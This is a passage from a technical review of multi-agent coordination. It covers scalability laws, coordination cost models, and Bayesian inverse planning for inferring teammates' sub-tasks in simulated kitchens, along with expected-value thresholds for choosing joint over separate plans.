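The main text reports that this drift also occurs when the area open to the agents stays the same and only the grid around it grows, but the appendix does not support this. Under that condition, specialisation had no significant trend for either recipe, although the reward for three-onion soup still tended to fall. There were at most ten runs for each combination of size, recipe and condition, and some agents never learned to act usefully. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that a division of labour among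 trained agents is the fastest one, since narrow roles may just be easier to learn.

People appear to respond to the same limits. *People evaluate idle collaborators based on their impact on task efficiency* (Mieczkowski, Turner and colleagues, 2024) asked participants to judge an idle team member. The researchers varied the group size, the amount of work and the number of tools. Participants found idleness more acceptable when that person's help would have saved less time. A variant of Amdahl's law that included all three factors fitted their judgments better than simpler rules did.

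*Resource bottlenecks determine when human and machine teams decide to specialise* (2026) reports seven experiments on how pairs divide work. The behaviour of human pairs closely matched the predicted effects of bottlenecks. Trained AI pairs often reached similar solutions, but some differences reflected biases in training, and others arose because the agents could time their movements precisely enough to get around a bottleneck, which human pairs could not do.

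### What the soup experiments compare

Generalists and specialists in these experiments both divide the work. Two generalists each make their own soup, while two specialists each do some of the steps of the same soup. Neither arrangement is a joint plan for one sub-task, such as passing a tomato across a closed counter, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether a cook should help with a teammate's current sub-task. They help to estimate how much time the cook could save by doing separate work instead. If the only pot is in use, for example, starting a second soup may save little time.

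The specialisation score cannot show how often agents chose to share a sub-task. Two agents who both carry onions to the same pot and take turns serving would score close to 0, just like two agents making separate soups. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out generalists who switch roles instead of cooking independently. The model also assumes that agents are equally capable, that they lose nothing by switching sub-tasks, and that one sub-task ends before the next begins, although in a real kitchen a cook can fetch a bowl while the soup is cooking.

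### When more agents make a team slower

Under Amdahl's law, an extra agent may add very little, but it never makes the team slower. In practice it can, because agents wait for each other, block each other's way and spend time keeping their plans consistent. The performance analyst Neil Gunther added a term for such costs in what he called the universal scalability law:

*S*(*n*) = *n* / (1 + α(*n* − 1) + β*n*(*n* − 1))

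The constant α covers contention, such as queueing for the only knife. With β = 0 the formula is Amdahl's law, and α is the serial share 1 − *p*. The constant β covers the work of keeping agents consistent with one another. Since *n*(*n* − 1) is twice the number of pairs in the team, this work grows roughly with the square of the team's size, while the available labour grows only in proportion to the team's size.

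With the invented values α = 0.1 and β = 0.02, the two laws soon diverge:

| Agents | Amdahl's law | Gunther's law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 2.78 |
| 7 | 4.38 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 2.70 |
| 20 | 6.90 | 1.90 |
| 50 | 8.47 | 0.91 |

Speedup peaks near *n* = √((1 − α)/β), which is about 6.7 here, so the best team has seven agents. Fifty agents would take longer than one, which means a speedup below 1. Such speedups are common in programs whose computations depend closely on each other's data or timing, according to notes on parallel computing from Indiana University.

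Gunther's law describes the shape of the curve well, but analysts usually find α and β by fitting the law to the measured performance of teams of several sizes. A new team has no such measurements, and the constants don't show whether time was lost to queueing, talking or doing the same job twice.

### Separating the costs of coordination

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, describe these losses separately. They trained a language model to work as an organisation, in which a chief executive agent can hire up to eight specialists and all of them communicate through a message board. Their cost model starts from Amdahl's law and gives the team's time relative to one agent's:

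τ = (1 − *p*) + *p*/(*n*φρ) + *d*

Here φ is the share of the agents' time spent on the task rather than on communication, and ρ is the useful share of their parallel work, which falls when agents duplicate or interfere with each other's work. The last term, *d*, is any coordination delay during which no work gets done. The speedup is 1/τ.

A team beats a single agent if τ is below 1, which means that *p*/(*n*φρ) must be smaller than *p* − *d*. If *d* is smaller than *p*, this gives the condition

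*n*φρ > *p*/(*p* − *d*)

If *d* is equal to or greater than *p*, a team of any size takes at least as long as one agent. Even an unlimited number of agents could save at most *p*, and the delay adds at least that much.

For a job with *p* = 0.5, assuming φ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.9 at every team size, five agents have a speedup of about 1.35 when the delay is 0.1, compared with 1.67 under Amdahl's law. With a delay of 0.4, a team needs at least seven agents to be faster than one agent, and seven are faster by less than 0.1%. With a delay of 0.5, no team is faster than a single agent, however many agents it has.

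In reality, φ changes with team size in a way that depends on who talks to whom. Suppose each communication channel takes a fraction *c* of an agent's time. If everyone talks to everyone, φ = 1 − *c*(*n* − 1). In a reporting tree, where every agent except the top one reports to one manager, the average is φ = 1 − 2*c*(*n* − 1)/*n*. With *c* = 0.05, eleven fully connected agents do the task work of 5.5 agents who never communicate, and 21 have no time left for the task. In a tree, eleven agents do the work of ten, and every further agent adds to the total. The average can hide a bottleneck, though, since a manager with ten direct reports would spend half its time communicating with them.

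Zarov and colleagues found that coordination took 12% of working time in organisations that could hire one specialist and 30% in those that could hire eight. The tree model fitted these data well, while the fully connected model fitted worse than a flat line. The comparison depends partly on counting the use of shared documents as coordination. The agents also chose how many specialists to hire, so they may have formed larger teams for harder tasks.

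Organisations that could hire two to four specialists earned the most reward when they spent 5–15% of their time on coordination, and those that could hire five to eight did best at 15–20%. Both did worse than average with almost no coordination or with more than 40%. This fits the model, in which communication lowers φ but can raise ρ by preventing duplicated work. However, the effects were small, and heavy coordination may be a sign of a difficult task. In a separate test on tasks lasting up to 12 hours, organisations that could hire eight specialists finished no better than a single agent.

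The cooks in Wang and colleagues' kitchens spend no time on messages, so φ stays at 1. They lose time through ρ when two of them set out to chop the same tomato, and through *d* when one waits at the counter for a hand-off that the other isn't planning. A cook can't estimate either loss from the recipe and floor plan alone, because both depend on what its teammates are doing.

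## Inferring what the other agents are working on

An agent running Bayesian Delegation works out what its teammates are doing by inverse planning, which means it looks at their actions and infers which aim would make them sensible. This reverses ordinary planning, which starts from an aim and looks for actions that would achieve it. For example, if a cook walks straight past the lettuce to reach the tomato, it is probably not trying to chop the lettuce.

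### The belief update

The agent applies this reasoning to whole allocations, so its conclusion covers everyone in the team at once:

1. It lists the allocations that are possible at the moment, leaving out any that include a sub-task that cannot start yet.
2. It gives each allocation a prior probability, which is higher if the team could finish the sub-tasks quickly.
3. After each time step, it calculates how sensible every agent's action would have been under each allocation.
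4. It multiplies each allocation's probability by the result.
5. It divides all the probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.

The agent repeats steps 3 to 5 until the team finishes a sub-task or can start a new one. It then returns to step 1 with fresh priors.

Wang and colleagues write the posterior, the probability of an allocation *ta* after a history *H* of states and actions, as

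*P*(*ta* | *H*) ∝ *P*(*ta*) · ∏ₜ *P*(**a**ₜ | *s*ₜ, *ta*)

This is Bayes' rule. *P*(*ta*) is the prior, the product runs over the time steps so far, and ∝ means "is proportional to", which is why the agent has to divide by the total at the end. The probability of one time step's actions is

*P*(**a**ₜ | *s*ₜ, *ta*) ∝ ∏ᵢ exp(β · *Q*(*s*ₜ, *a*ᵢ, τᵢ))

where τᵢ is the sub-task that *ta* gives to agent *i*, and *Q* rates the action *a*ᵢ as a move towards finishing that sub-task. A planner has to calculate *Q*, so the agent solves a planning problem for each sub-task it considers.

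The exponent in the formula for the actions should be −β · *Q*. The main text describes *Q* as expected future reward, but the appendix defines it as a cost, which the planner minimises. Without the minus sign, the worst actions would be the most likely.

The parameter β sets how closely the agent expects others to follow the best plan. At β = 0, the agent expects them to act at random, so it learns nothing from watching them. As β grows, it expects fewer mistakes, and a single wasted step can nearly rule out an allocation. Wang and colleagues used β = 1.3, which they fitted to the judgments of people who watched the same kitchens.

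### One update in numbers

Suppose a cook stands in a narrow corridor with the tomato at one end and the lettuce at the other. It can step towards the tomato, stay put, or step towards the lettuce. The costs below are invented, and the probabilities follow from them with β = 1.3.

| Action | Cost under "chop tomato" | Probability | Cost under "chop lettuce" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the tomato | 4 | 0.743 | 6 | 0.055 |
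| Stay | 5 | 0.202 | 5 | 0.202 |
| Away from the tomato | 6 | 0.055 | 4 | 0.743 |

An observer starts with a probability of 0.5 for each sub-task, then sees the cook step towards the tomato. The probability of "chop tomato" rises to 0.743 / (0.743 + 0.055), or about 0.93. A second step in the same direction raises it above 0.99. If the cook had stayed put, the probabilities would not have changed, because staying is equally likely under both sub-tasks.

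With β = 0.5, the first step would have raised the probability only to 0.73. With the sign error, the first step would have lowered the probability to 0.07.

In Wang and colleagues' kitchens, each time step has an invented cost of 1 and moving adds 0.1, so on open floor a step in the wrong direction costs 2.2 more than a step in the right one. These costs are about the right size because they let evidence about an agent's sub-task build up quickly, and a sub-task may last only a few steps.

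The same calculation works for two cooks. The four allocations of tomato and lettuce each start with a probability of 0.25. If cook *i* steps towards the tomato while cook *j* stands still, the probabilities of "both on the tomato" and "*i* on the tomato, *j* on the lettuce" each rise to about 0.47. The observer now knows what *i* is doing, but cannot tell whether the cooks are sharing the sub-task or dividing the work. If *j* then steps towards the tomato while *i* pauses, the probability that both are on the tomato rises to about 0.87.

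This example assumes that a task takes the same effort whether or not the cooks share it, but a joint plan can change the effort required. If a closed counter separates the cooks, a cook has little reason to carry the tomato to the counter unless somebody on the other side is going to pick it up, so this one action is evidence of sharing.

### Why agents judge themselves from outside

In Bayesian Delegation, an agent infers the whole team's allocation of sub-tasks, including its own, using only the history that everyone has seen. It ignores what it privately intended a moment earlier.

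Inferring its own intention from its visible actions helps an agent coordinate, because it then reasons from the same evidence as its teammates. Suppose cook *i* has chosen the tomato but has to step around *j*, and so moves towards the lettuce. To *j*, *i* now appears to be going for the lettuce. If *i* relied on its own intention, it would stay certain about the tomato while *j* planned as if *i* were getting the lettuce. If *i* judges itself by its movements, it gets the same impression as *j* and can go along with it. However, *i* then ignores what it knew about its own intention, and may drop a good plan because of one misleading step.

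Agents that see the same history may still disagree, because each one calculates *Q* for itself. Their planner keeps an upper and a lower bound on each cost and narrows the gap by simulating up to 100 possible runs. Chance affects which runs it explores, so two agents can arrive at slightly different costs for the same action. Each agent acts on the allocation it finds most probable, so these differences rarely matter when one allocation is much more probable than the others. But if *i* gives sharing a probability of 0.51 and *j* gives it 0.49, they follow different plans.

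The agents' next actions provide evidence that often resolves who is working on what. In one run of the Salad recipe in Partial-Divider, both cooks were unsure at first who was chopping the lettuce, but they later ranked the possibilities the same way. They also converged on one of the recipe's three orders, plating the tomato before adding the lettuce.

### Where the inference fails

Inverse planning can tell two allocations apart only if they call for different actions. If the tomato and the lettuce lie in the same direction, a cook may take several steps before their path shows which one they are heading for. Waiting is also ambiguous, because a cook who stands at the counter may be expecting a hand-off, making way for someone or doing nothing useful. In such cases the inference depends on the prior, which may be wrong.

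The calculation assumes that every agent is pursuing one of the listed sub-tasks reasonably well. If a partner does something else, the probabilities still have to add up to 1, so the least bad explanation can look almost certain. For example, if a cook's movements have a probability of 0.001 under one allocation and 0.00001 under the only other one, the agent ends up 99% sure of the first, even though it explains the movements very badly. A lower β makes the agent allow for more planning mistakes, but it also makes the agent learn more slowly from partners who plan well.

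Some partners follow a routine without weighing up their options. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for such cases called ROTE. A language model uses observations of an agent to write many short Python programs that might produce its behaviour, such as "patrol the room counterclockwise". ROTE then uses Bayes' rule to weight the programs by how well they predict the agent's actions. Each program outputs one action per step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides the remaining ε among the other actions to allow for mistakes. Because the programs specify actions directly, ROTE doesn't need a planner to work out which actions would be sensible.

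ROTE predicted people's next moves in a simple grid world about as accurately as other people did. It predicted some repetitive patterns, such as moving in an L-shape, better than people did, but people were much better at anticipating goals such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. In a household simulator, restricting ROTE's programs to a strict set of states and transitions made the predictions worse, and Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning might suit such tasks better. ROTE also predicts actions without identifying the goal behind them, so a cook deciding whether to help would still have to work out which sub-task those actions belong to.

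Another limit is that the list of allocations grows quickly with the number of agents. With five open sub-tasks, there are 5⁴ = 625 allocations for four agents and 3,125 for five. The start conditions keep the list short in the test kitchens. At the beginning of Salad, only the two chopping sub-tasks are open, which gives four allocations for two cooks and 16 for four. A restaurant kitchen with several orders under way would have more sub-tasks open at once, and so a longer list.

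Much of the computation for a long list of allocations is repetitive. With five sub-tasks and four cooks, any of 15 groups of cooks could take on each sub-task, so 75 plans could in principle cover all 625 allocations. Wang and colleagues' published procedure instead goes through the allocations one by one. Each joint plan also takes a lot of computation, since four cooks with five moves each have 625 joint moves at every step. Even with two cooks, a simulation took roughly three hours on one processor core.

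Training can replace some of this calculation. Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio (2025), in *ToMCAT*, note that explicit Bayesian updates can become intractable as teammates are added. They trained a neural network on the behaviour of a known family of agents in a simulated cooking task. From an agent's past and recent observations, the network predicts each teammate's next action and what that teammate cares about. The network needs no list of allocations but, unlike Bayesian Delegation, it needs training data from agents that resemble the future teammates.

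### How closely the inferences match people's

Wang and colleagues tested whether people draw similar conclusions from the same movements. They recruited 60 participants online and kept the 45 whose answers to two practice questions showed they understood the task. Each participant watched six short scenes of two cooks working and made 51 judgments as the scenes unfolded. Typically, they judged how likely it was that the blue chef was plating the tomato alone, that the red chef was, or that they were doing it together. Participants answered with sliders running from "not likely at all" to "certainly". The researchers turned each person's answers into probabilities, averaged them across participants and compared the averages with the probabilities from five models.

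| Model | How it differs from Bayesian Delegation | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | — | 0.779 |
| Uniform Priors | Starts with equal probabilities | 0.689 |
| Fixed Beliefs | Never updates its probabilities | 0.686 |
| Divide and Conquer | Excludes shared sub-tasks | 0.556 |
| Greedy | Ignores what teammates are doing | 0.172 |

The informed prior and the updating seem to contribute about equally, since removing either lowers the correlation by about 0.09. Removing shared sub-tasks lowers it more. This is partly due to the test's design, because the questions offered "working together" as an option and Divide and Conquer always rules it out. Still, participants were free to rate that option as unlikely, and a model that always ruled it out fitted their ratings poorly.

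One scene shows why updating matters. A cook puts a tomato down on the counter, which could mean that it is passing the tomato on for plating or freeing its hands to chop the lettuce. Bayesian Delegation's prior did not match people's expectations here, but Wang and colleagues report that its probabilities were correct by the end of the scene. In some other scenes, it gave the highest probability to the same allocation as people did, but that probability was much higher than theirs.

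A correlation of 0.779 means that the model accounts for about 61% of the variation in the average judgments. Wang and colleagues chose β to maximise this correlation, which inflates it somewhat, although a single parameter leaves little room for overfitting. The conditions were also easier than in a real kitchen, because participants saw a list of the open sub-tasks and had no cooking to do while they watched. The results therefore support inverse planning as an account of how people interpret a scene they are watching, but are weaker evidence of what people infer while working in one.

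### Inferring who is teamed with whom

In Wang and colleagues' kitchens, the agents know they are all on the same side. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, had earlier used inverse planning in a game where it was unknown who was on the same side. The game was a stag hunt with three hunters, two stags and two hares on a grid. A hare is worth one point to the hunter who catches it. A stag is worth 20 points, but at least two hunters have to enter its square at the same moment, and they split the points. The game ends with the first catch, so each hunter has to decide early whether to join a team.

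The hypotheses in this model are team structures, such as "A and B are hunting together and C is on its own". The model predicts behaviour under each structure using two kinds of planning. Hunters on the same team act as if one planner controlled them all and maximised their total reward, while a hunter outside the team chooses its best response, the plan that does best given a prediction of what the others will do. Nesting the two can also produce subtler cases, such as a hunter who plays along with a team in order to betray it. The observer then updates its probabilities as in Bayesian Delegation, with its own β.

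Shum and colleagues showed 37 people nine scenes and asked them to rate, at three points in each scene, how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating. The model's probabilities followed these ratings closely. A single move was often enough for both the people and the model to judge whether hunters were cooperating. In one scene, hunter A seems to follow B towards a stag and then turns back for a hare, and this reversal changed both the people's judgements and the model's.

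People were quicker than the model to see cooperation in one scene, and giving cooperative structures a higher prior brought the model closer to them. The model's answers were also closer to 0 and 1 than people's, much like Bayesian Delegation's overconfidence in some of the kitchen scenes. Multiplying in every step at full weight may produce certainty faster than people reach it.

In Shum and colleagues' study, averaging over all the team structures matched people's ratings better than picking the single structure that fitted best. Averaging made little difference when people were asked to predict the hunters' next moves, perhaps because they had to commit to one answer. Bayesian Delegation keeps the full set of probabilities but acts only on the most probable allocation, so it behaves the same whether that allocation has a probability of 51% or 99%.

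A hunting team is similar to a group of agents sharing a sub-task, but it is easier to recognise than cooks working together in a kitchen. Hunters who want the same stag have to converge on it, and Shum and colleagues acknowledge that all their scenes involve such convergence. Two cooks passing a tomato over a counter may never stand next to each other. The method also scales poorly, because the number of possible team structures grows quickly with the number of agents.

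### Matching a partner to known types

Researchers on ad hoc teamwork often define a set of partner types in advance so that the agent doesn't have to plan during inference. A type is a complete way of behaving, such as "always fetches the nearest ingredient". The agent observes its partner, updates the probability of each type, and uses a response prepared for the most likely ones. *HBA*, which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy proposed in 2013, takes a similar approach. According to *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022), Bayesian updating is the dominant way to identify a partner's type, and researchers commonly start with equal probabilities for all types.

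The survey also describes methods that compare the partner with stored experience. After each change in the state of the world, PLASTIC-Policy searches its records of each earlier team for the starting state most similar to the one before the change. The closer the recorded next state is to the actual one, the more likely the agent is to be working with that kind of team. AATEAM trains one neural network per type and uses a longer stretch of behaviour, which helps when a single step would fit several types.

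Checking types takes little computation because the agent only has to look up or run a known behaviour. But a type describes how a partner generally behaves, not its current allocation, which may last only a few steps. An agent may know that a partner prefers tomatoes without knowing whether it wants help with a particular one. A new partner may also fit none of the types, and the agent will then confidently choose the closest type even though it is wrong.

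An agent can identify a partner's type correctly and still respond badly. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023) points out that partners of the same type differ from each other, and that most methods ignore this variation when they train a response. As an invented example, suppose all the tomato-loving cooks an agent practises with are fast. The agent may learn to leave the tomatoes to such partners, and then do badly with a slow tomato-lover.

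### Guesses in words

Language models make it possible to start without a fixed list of either types or allocations. In Hypothetical Minds, an agent that Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built on GPT-4, the language model writes its guesses about a partner in plain English. It then predicts the partner's next behaviour from each guess separately. A guess earns a reward *r* of 1 if its prediction is right and −1 if it is wrong, and its value *V* changes by

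*V* ← *V* + 0.3 · (*r* − *V*)

Once a guess reaches a value of 0.7, the agent bases its plans on it. A guess that starts at zero needs four correct predictions in a row to pass this threshold, which bring its value to 0.76. One wrong prediction then cuts it to 0.23. The language model also receives its best earlier guesses when it writes new ones, so it can refine them.

Cross and colleagues describe this as an approximation of Bayesian inference, but the values are not probabilities and do not have to add up to 1. All the guesses can therefore score badly at once, and the agent can then tell that it has not understood its partner yet. Recent predictions also count for more than old ones, which helps when the partner changes its strategy. With several partners, the agent keeps a separate set of guesses for each. This avoids the exponential growth of the allocation list, but the guesses about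 different partners may not fit together into one allocation.

Cross and colleagues tested Hypothetical Minds in four games, including one where two players make tomato soup in a divided kitchen. Each side of the kitchen is better placed for some of the steps, and the partners ranged from skilled to completely unresponsive. Hypothetical Minds earned more than the other language-model agents and the trained agents with every partner, and its lead was larger when the partner was useful. It is less clear that scoring the guesses caused this, because the researchers used a competitive game based on rock, paper, scissors, not the kitchen, when they removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

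More recent work has moved back towards explicit inverse planning. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a person see a construction target from different viewpoints, and the robot has to infer the person's view. A language model generates actions the person would plausibly take under each candidate goal, then assesses how well they match what the person has done. This is the calculation in Bayesian Delegation with a language model in place of the planner, so the result depends on how well the language model predicts other people's plans. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bayesian update over a fixed list of a partner's skills, and its agent outscored Hypothetical Minds in most of the kitchens tested.

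An agent's inferences about its teammates do not always improve the team's performance. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 68 people make burgers in a simulated kitchen with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small language model. Each person worked with one version of the agent that made inferences about them and one that did not. The inferences had no significant effect on the team's performance, but people felt that the agent understood them better when it made them. They based this impression more on how the agent moved around the kitchen than on its messages.

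## Choosing between a joint plan and separate plans

In Bayesian Delegation, an agent with a good idea of what its teammates are doing uses no separate step to choose its own work. At every time step, it takes the most probable allocation, finds its own sub-task in it and plans its next move. If the allocation puts a teammate on the same sub-task, the agent makes a joint plan. Otherwise it makes its own plan and treats the teammate as an obstacle to avoid.

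The decision to share or divide therefore depends entirely on the probabilities. These come from the prior and from the belief update, which uses the agents' movements. Only the prior depends on how good each allocation is.

### How the prior ranks allocations

Allocations with a sub-task that cannot start yet have a prior of zero. For each remaining allocation *ta* in state *s*, Wang and colleagues set the prior as

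*P*(*ta*) ∝ Σ 1/*V*τ(*s*)

where the sum runs over the sub-tasks τ in the allocation. They call *V* the estimated value of the state, but their planner works with costs, so *V* is roughly the number of steps still needed to finish the sub-task. A small *V* gives a large 1/*V*, and allocations that the team can finish quickly start with a higher probability.

The sum can be read as a speed. A sub-task that needs five more steps progresses at a fifth of a sub-task per step, and one that needs ten progresses at a tenth. If the cooks work on both at once, their combined speed is 0.3 sub-tasks per step. The prior gives the highest probability to the allocation with the highest combined speed.

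The prior over allocations has most influence at the start of a sub-task. With the movement costs and the value of β that Wang and colleagues used, an agent on open floor is about 17 times as likely to step in the right direction as in the wrong one. If one allocation starts out only 1.5 times as probable as another, one clear step can reverse their order.

When the agent starts again with fresh priors, it discards its accumulated evidence, but the cooks' current positions still reflect some of that evidence. A cook who has gone halfway to the lettuce is closer to it than before, so *V* is lower for the allocations in which that cook chops the lettuce.

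In the cognitive science conference version, Wang and colleagues used a cruder prior that lacks this advantage. It was based on the inverse of the distance between the two objects that a sub-task brings together, such as the tomato and the knife. That distance does not depend on which cooks do the chopping or how many take part. The prior could therefore favour a nearby tomato over a distant lettuce, but it did not account for whether a second cook would speed up the chopping.

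### Whether a shared sub-task counts once or twice

The formula for the newer prior does not specify how to count a sub-task that two agents share. If both cooks are on the tomato, the sum could include it once, because it is one sub-task, or twice, because two agents are assigned to it, and the two readings can lead to opposite decisions.

In an invented example, two cooks have to prepare a tomato, which takes five steps, and a lettuce, which takes ten. A second cook doesn't speed up either task, so they should divide the work.

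| Allocation | Prior if a shared sub-task counts once | Prior if it counts once per agent |
|---|---|---|
| *i* on the tomato, *j* on the lettuce | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| *i* on the lettuce, *j* on the tomato | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Both on the tomato | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Both on the lettuce | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The prior favours the two divided allocations if a shared task is counted once, but it favours putting both cooks on the tomato if the task is counted once per agent, even though one of them is no use there. With the per-agent count, the prior would still favour sharing the tomato if the second cook got in the way and lengthened the job from five steps to six.

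For two sub-tasks of equal length, counting once gives the right answer. If each takes one agent ten steps, dividing them finishes both in ten steps, and doing them together one after the other is faster only if each joint effort takes fewer than five. The prior switches to sharing at the same point, because 1/5 = 1/10 + 1/10. Counting once per agent switches to sharing as soon as each joint effort takes fewer than ten steps. Two cooks who need nine steps together for each sub-task would then take 18 steps over work they could have divided and finished in ten.

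Several details in the text suggest which reading is correct. Wang and colleagues index the product in the likelihood of the agents' actions by agent, but they index the sum in the prior by sub-task. Their pseudocode also evaluates the whole team's joint action once for each sub-task, which would count the same evidence twice if a shared sub-task appeared twice. In their book chapter on the method, they plot the beliefs about each sub-task as three curves, one for each agent alone and one for the two jointly, so they seem to treat a pair as a single unit that takes on a sub-task. They also describe the prior as favouring allocations that take less time, which it would not do in the tomato example under the second reading.

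Counting once is therefore the more likely meaning. The journal version repeats the formula without clarifying it, and one line of the pseudocode suggests the other reading, because an agent looks up its sub-task as if the allocation were a list with one entry per agent. The code is public, so anyone rebuilding the method can check it before relying on either reading.

Even under the better reading, an allocation can score well when one of its assignments is impossible. Suppose a closed counter separates the cooks. Cook *i* could plate a chopped tomato alone in five steps, while chopping the lettuce, which is on *j*'s side, would take both cooks twelve. If *j* cannot chop the lettuce alone, *V* is infinite for that sub-task, so it adds nothing to the sum. The allocation "*i* plates the tomato, *j* chops the lettuce alone" scores 1/5, against 1/12 for chopping the lettuce together. The prior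 therefore gives more weight to the allocation in which *j* has a job that *j* can never finish, even though *j* could be carrying the lettuce to the counter instead.

The planner's starting estimates don't help an agent choose between a joint plan and separate plans. The lower bound on the cost is the grid distance between the objects, without accounting for barriers, and the upper bound leaves out the time agents might save by passing things to each other. An agent has to simulate enough runs to learn that a route is blocked or that a hand-off would be quicker.

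In an early abstract, Wang and colleagues say that cooperation emerges when agents judge joint planning to be better than planning alone. This overstates how much that judgment matters. Agents compare the speeds of the two options when they set the prior, but evidence about what the team seems to be doing can later outweigh that comparison.

### When the most probable allocation is a poor bet

Acting on the most probable allocation can mean acting on a prediction that is probably false. Suppose cook *i* has reached these probabilities for two sub-tasks, A and B:

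| Allocation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both on A | 0.40 |
| *i* on A, *j* on B | 0.35 |
| Both on B | 0.25 |

The most probable allocation is "both on A", so cook *i* makes a joint plan for A that includes a hand-off with *j*. But *j* is on B in the other two allocations, which have a combined probability of 0.60, so *j* probably won't be available for the hand-off.

This gets worse with more open sub-tasks. With four, *i* might give a probability of 0.28 to sharing A and 0.24 to each of the three allocations in which *j* works on something else. *i* still chooses the joint plan, even though there is a 0.72 probability that *j* is working on another sub-task. Dividing the alternatives more finely makes each one less probable, but it doesn't make the joint plan more likely to work.

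An agent that maximises expected value would instead average the value of each option across all allocations, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a successful joint plan is worth 10 points, working on A alone is worth 6 whatever *j* does, and waiting for a partner who never comes is worth 2. The joint plan then has an expected value of 0.40 × 10 + 0.60 × 2 = 5.2, which is less than 6, so *i* should work alone.

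Choosing the most probable allocation is the best policy only when all correct guesses are equally good and all wrong guesses are equally bad. This is rarely true in a kitchen, where a cook who wrongly expects help may get stuck at the counter, while one who wrongly expects to work alone may just finish a little later.

The rule works better when all the agents use it. If *j* runs the same algorithm with the same probabilities, *j* will also pick "both on A", and the joint plan will work. The 0.60 is then a bad prediction of *j*'s next move, because *j* does not choose at random in proportion to the probabilities. Picking the top allocation serves as a convention, a shared reason to choose one plan over another, which Boutilier's cooks lacked. With a human partner, or an agent built differently, there is no such convention, and *i* needs to take the 0.60 into account.

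### A threshold for joining

The expected-value comparison gives a simple threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the partner will take part in the joint plan, *c* the value of successful joint work, *s* the value of the best work the agent could do alone, and *w* the value of being left waiting. Joining is worth more than working alone if

*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w* > *s*

Subtracting *w* from both sides gives *p*(*c* − *w*) > *s* − *w*. As long as *c* is greater than *w*, the agent should join if

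*p* > (*s* − *w*)/(*c* − *w*)

The numerator is what the agent could lose by joining instead of working alone. The denominator is the difference between the joint plan's best and worst results.

| Case (invented values) | *c* | *s* | *w* | Join if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Sharing helps only a little | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Waiting costs little | 10 | 6 | 5 | 0.20 |
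| The agent can do nothing useful alone | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharing is worse than working alone | 5 | 6 | 2 | Never |

When a task requires cooperation, the threshold falls to zero only if there is nothing else to do. If nobody can chop the tomato alone but there is lettuce within reach, *s* is the value of dealing with the lettuce, and joining is risky again.

The same threshold can be calculated in time steps. Suppose a sub-task takes ten steps alone and six together, and a cook whose partner doesn't come waits *x* steps before doing the whole job alone. Joining saves four steps if the partner comes and loses *x* if not, so it is worthwhile when the probability that the partner comes is above *x*/(*x* + 4). That probability must be above 0.5 for a cook who will wait four steps, but only above 0.2 for one who will wait a single step. How long to wait is a separate decision, but an agent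 that will give up quickly risks less by joining.

### The stag hunt

This choice has the structure of the stag hunt, a game that comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau and that Shum and colleagues used to study team inference. In the standard version, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together. Either can catch a hare alone, but a hare is worth less.

Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium, meaning that neither hunter would gain by switching alone, and so is each catching a hare. Both hunters prefer the stag, but they may settle for hares if each doubts that the other will turn up. The threshold is the probability of the other turning up above which a hunter should go for the stag. In Shum and colleagues' game, two hunters who share a stag get ten points each and a hare is worth one point, so the threshold is 0.1.

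The stag hunt is a slightly misleading model of a kitchen because the hunters keep their own points. A hunter who settles for a hare loses nothing when the other waits in vain for help with the stag. Cooks share one reward, so if *i* works alone while *j* waits at the counter for a hand-off, the team loses *j*'s time, and *i* should count that loss too.

Suppose the team gets 10 points if both cooks join, 6 if both work separately, and 2 if one joins and the other doesn't, whichever one is left waiting. Joining is now worth 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), and working alone is worth 2*p* + 6(1 − *p*). The threshold falls from one half to one third. In general it becomes

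*p* > (*s* − *w*)/((*s* − *w*) + (*c* − *w*))

This is always below one half when *c* is greater than *s*, so a cook with no idea whether the partner will join should choose the better joint plan.

At a probability of 0.40, the two versions have different answers. Working alone is better, by 6 to 5.2, when its value does not depend on the partner. If a stranded partner loses the team as much value as a stranded cook *i* would, joining is better, by 5.2 to 4.4, and Bayesian Delegation's choice is right. Real kitchens probably lie in between, because a partner who quickly notices that no help is coming can go and do something useful. The most-probable rule cannot distinguish between these kitchens.

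### Helping when the benefit exceeds the cost

Before Bayesian Delegation, *Incorporating Helpful Behavior into Collaborative Planning* (Kamar, Gal and Grosz, 2009) examined when an agent in a team that has already divided its work should leave its own part to help with someone else's. Its example is also a pair of cooks. Alice is making the main course for a dinner party and Bob is making an appetiser, but she doesn't know which one. She then discovers that a guest is allergic to mushrooms. If she goes to look for Bob, her own dish may spoil.

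Older theories of teamwork handled such cases with fixed logical rules. In Cohen and Levesque's theory, for instance, an agent that discovers a goal is impossible has to tell the group. Rules like this don't account for the time and effort of telling the group. In Kamar and colleagues' approach, an agent helps if the group's expected gain is greater than its expected loss, which includes the helper's time and the trouble other members have in adapting their plans.

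In an example with invented values, Alice thinks there is a 70% chance that Bob is using mushrooms, and an appetiser that every guest can eat is worth 10 points. If she leaves the stove to find him, there is a 30% chance that she ruins a main course worth 20 points. The expected benefit of going is 7 points and the expected loss is 6, so she should go. If she thought there was only a 50% chance of mushrooms, the expected benefit would fall to 5 and she should stay at the stove.

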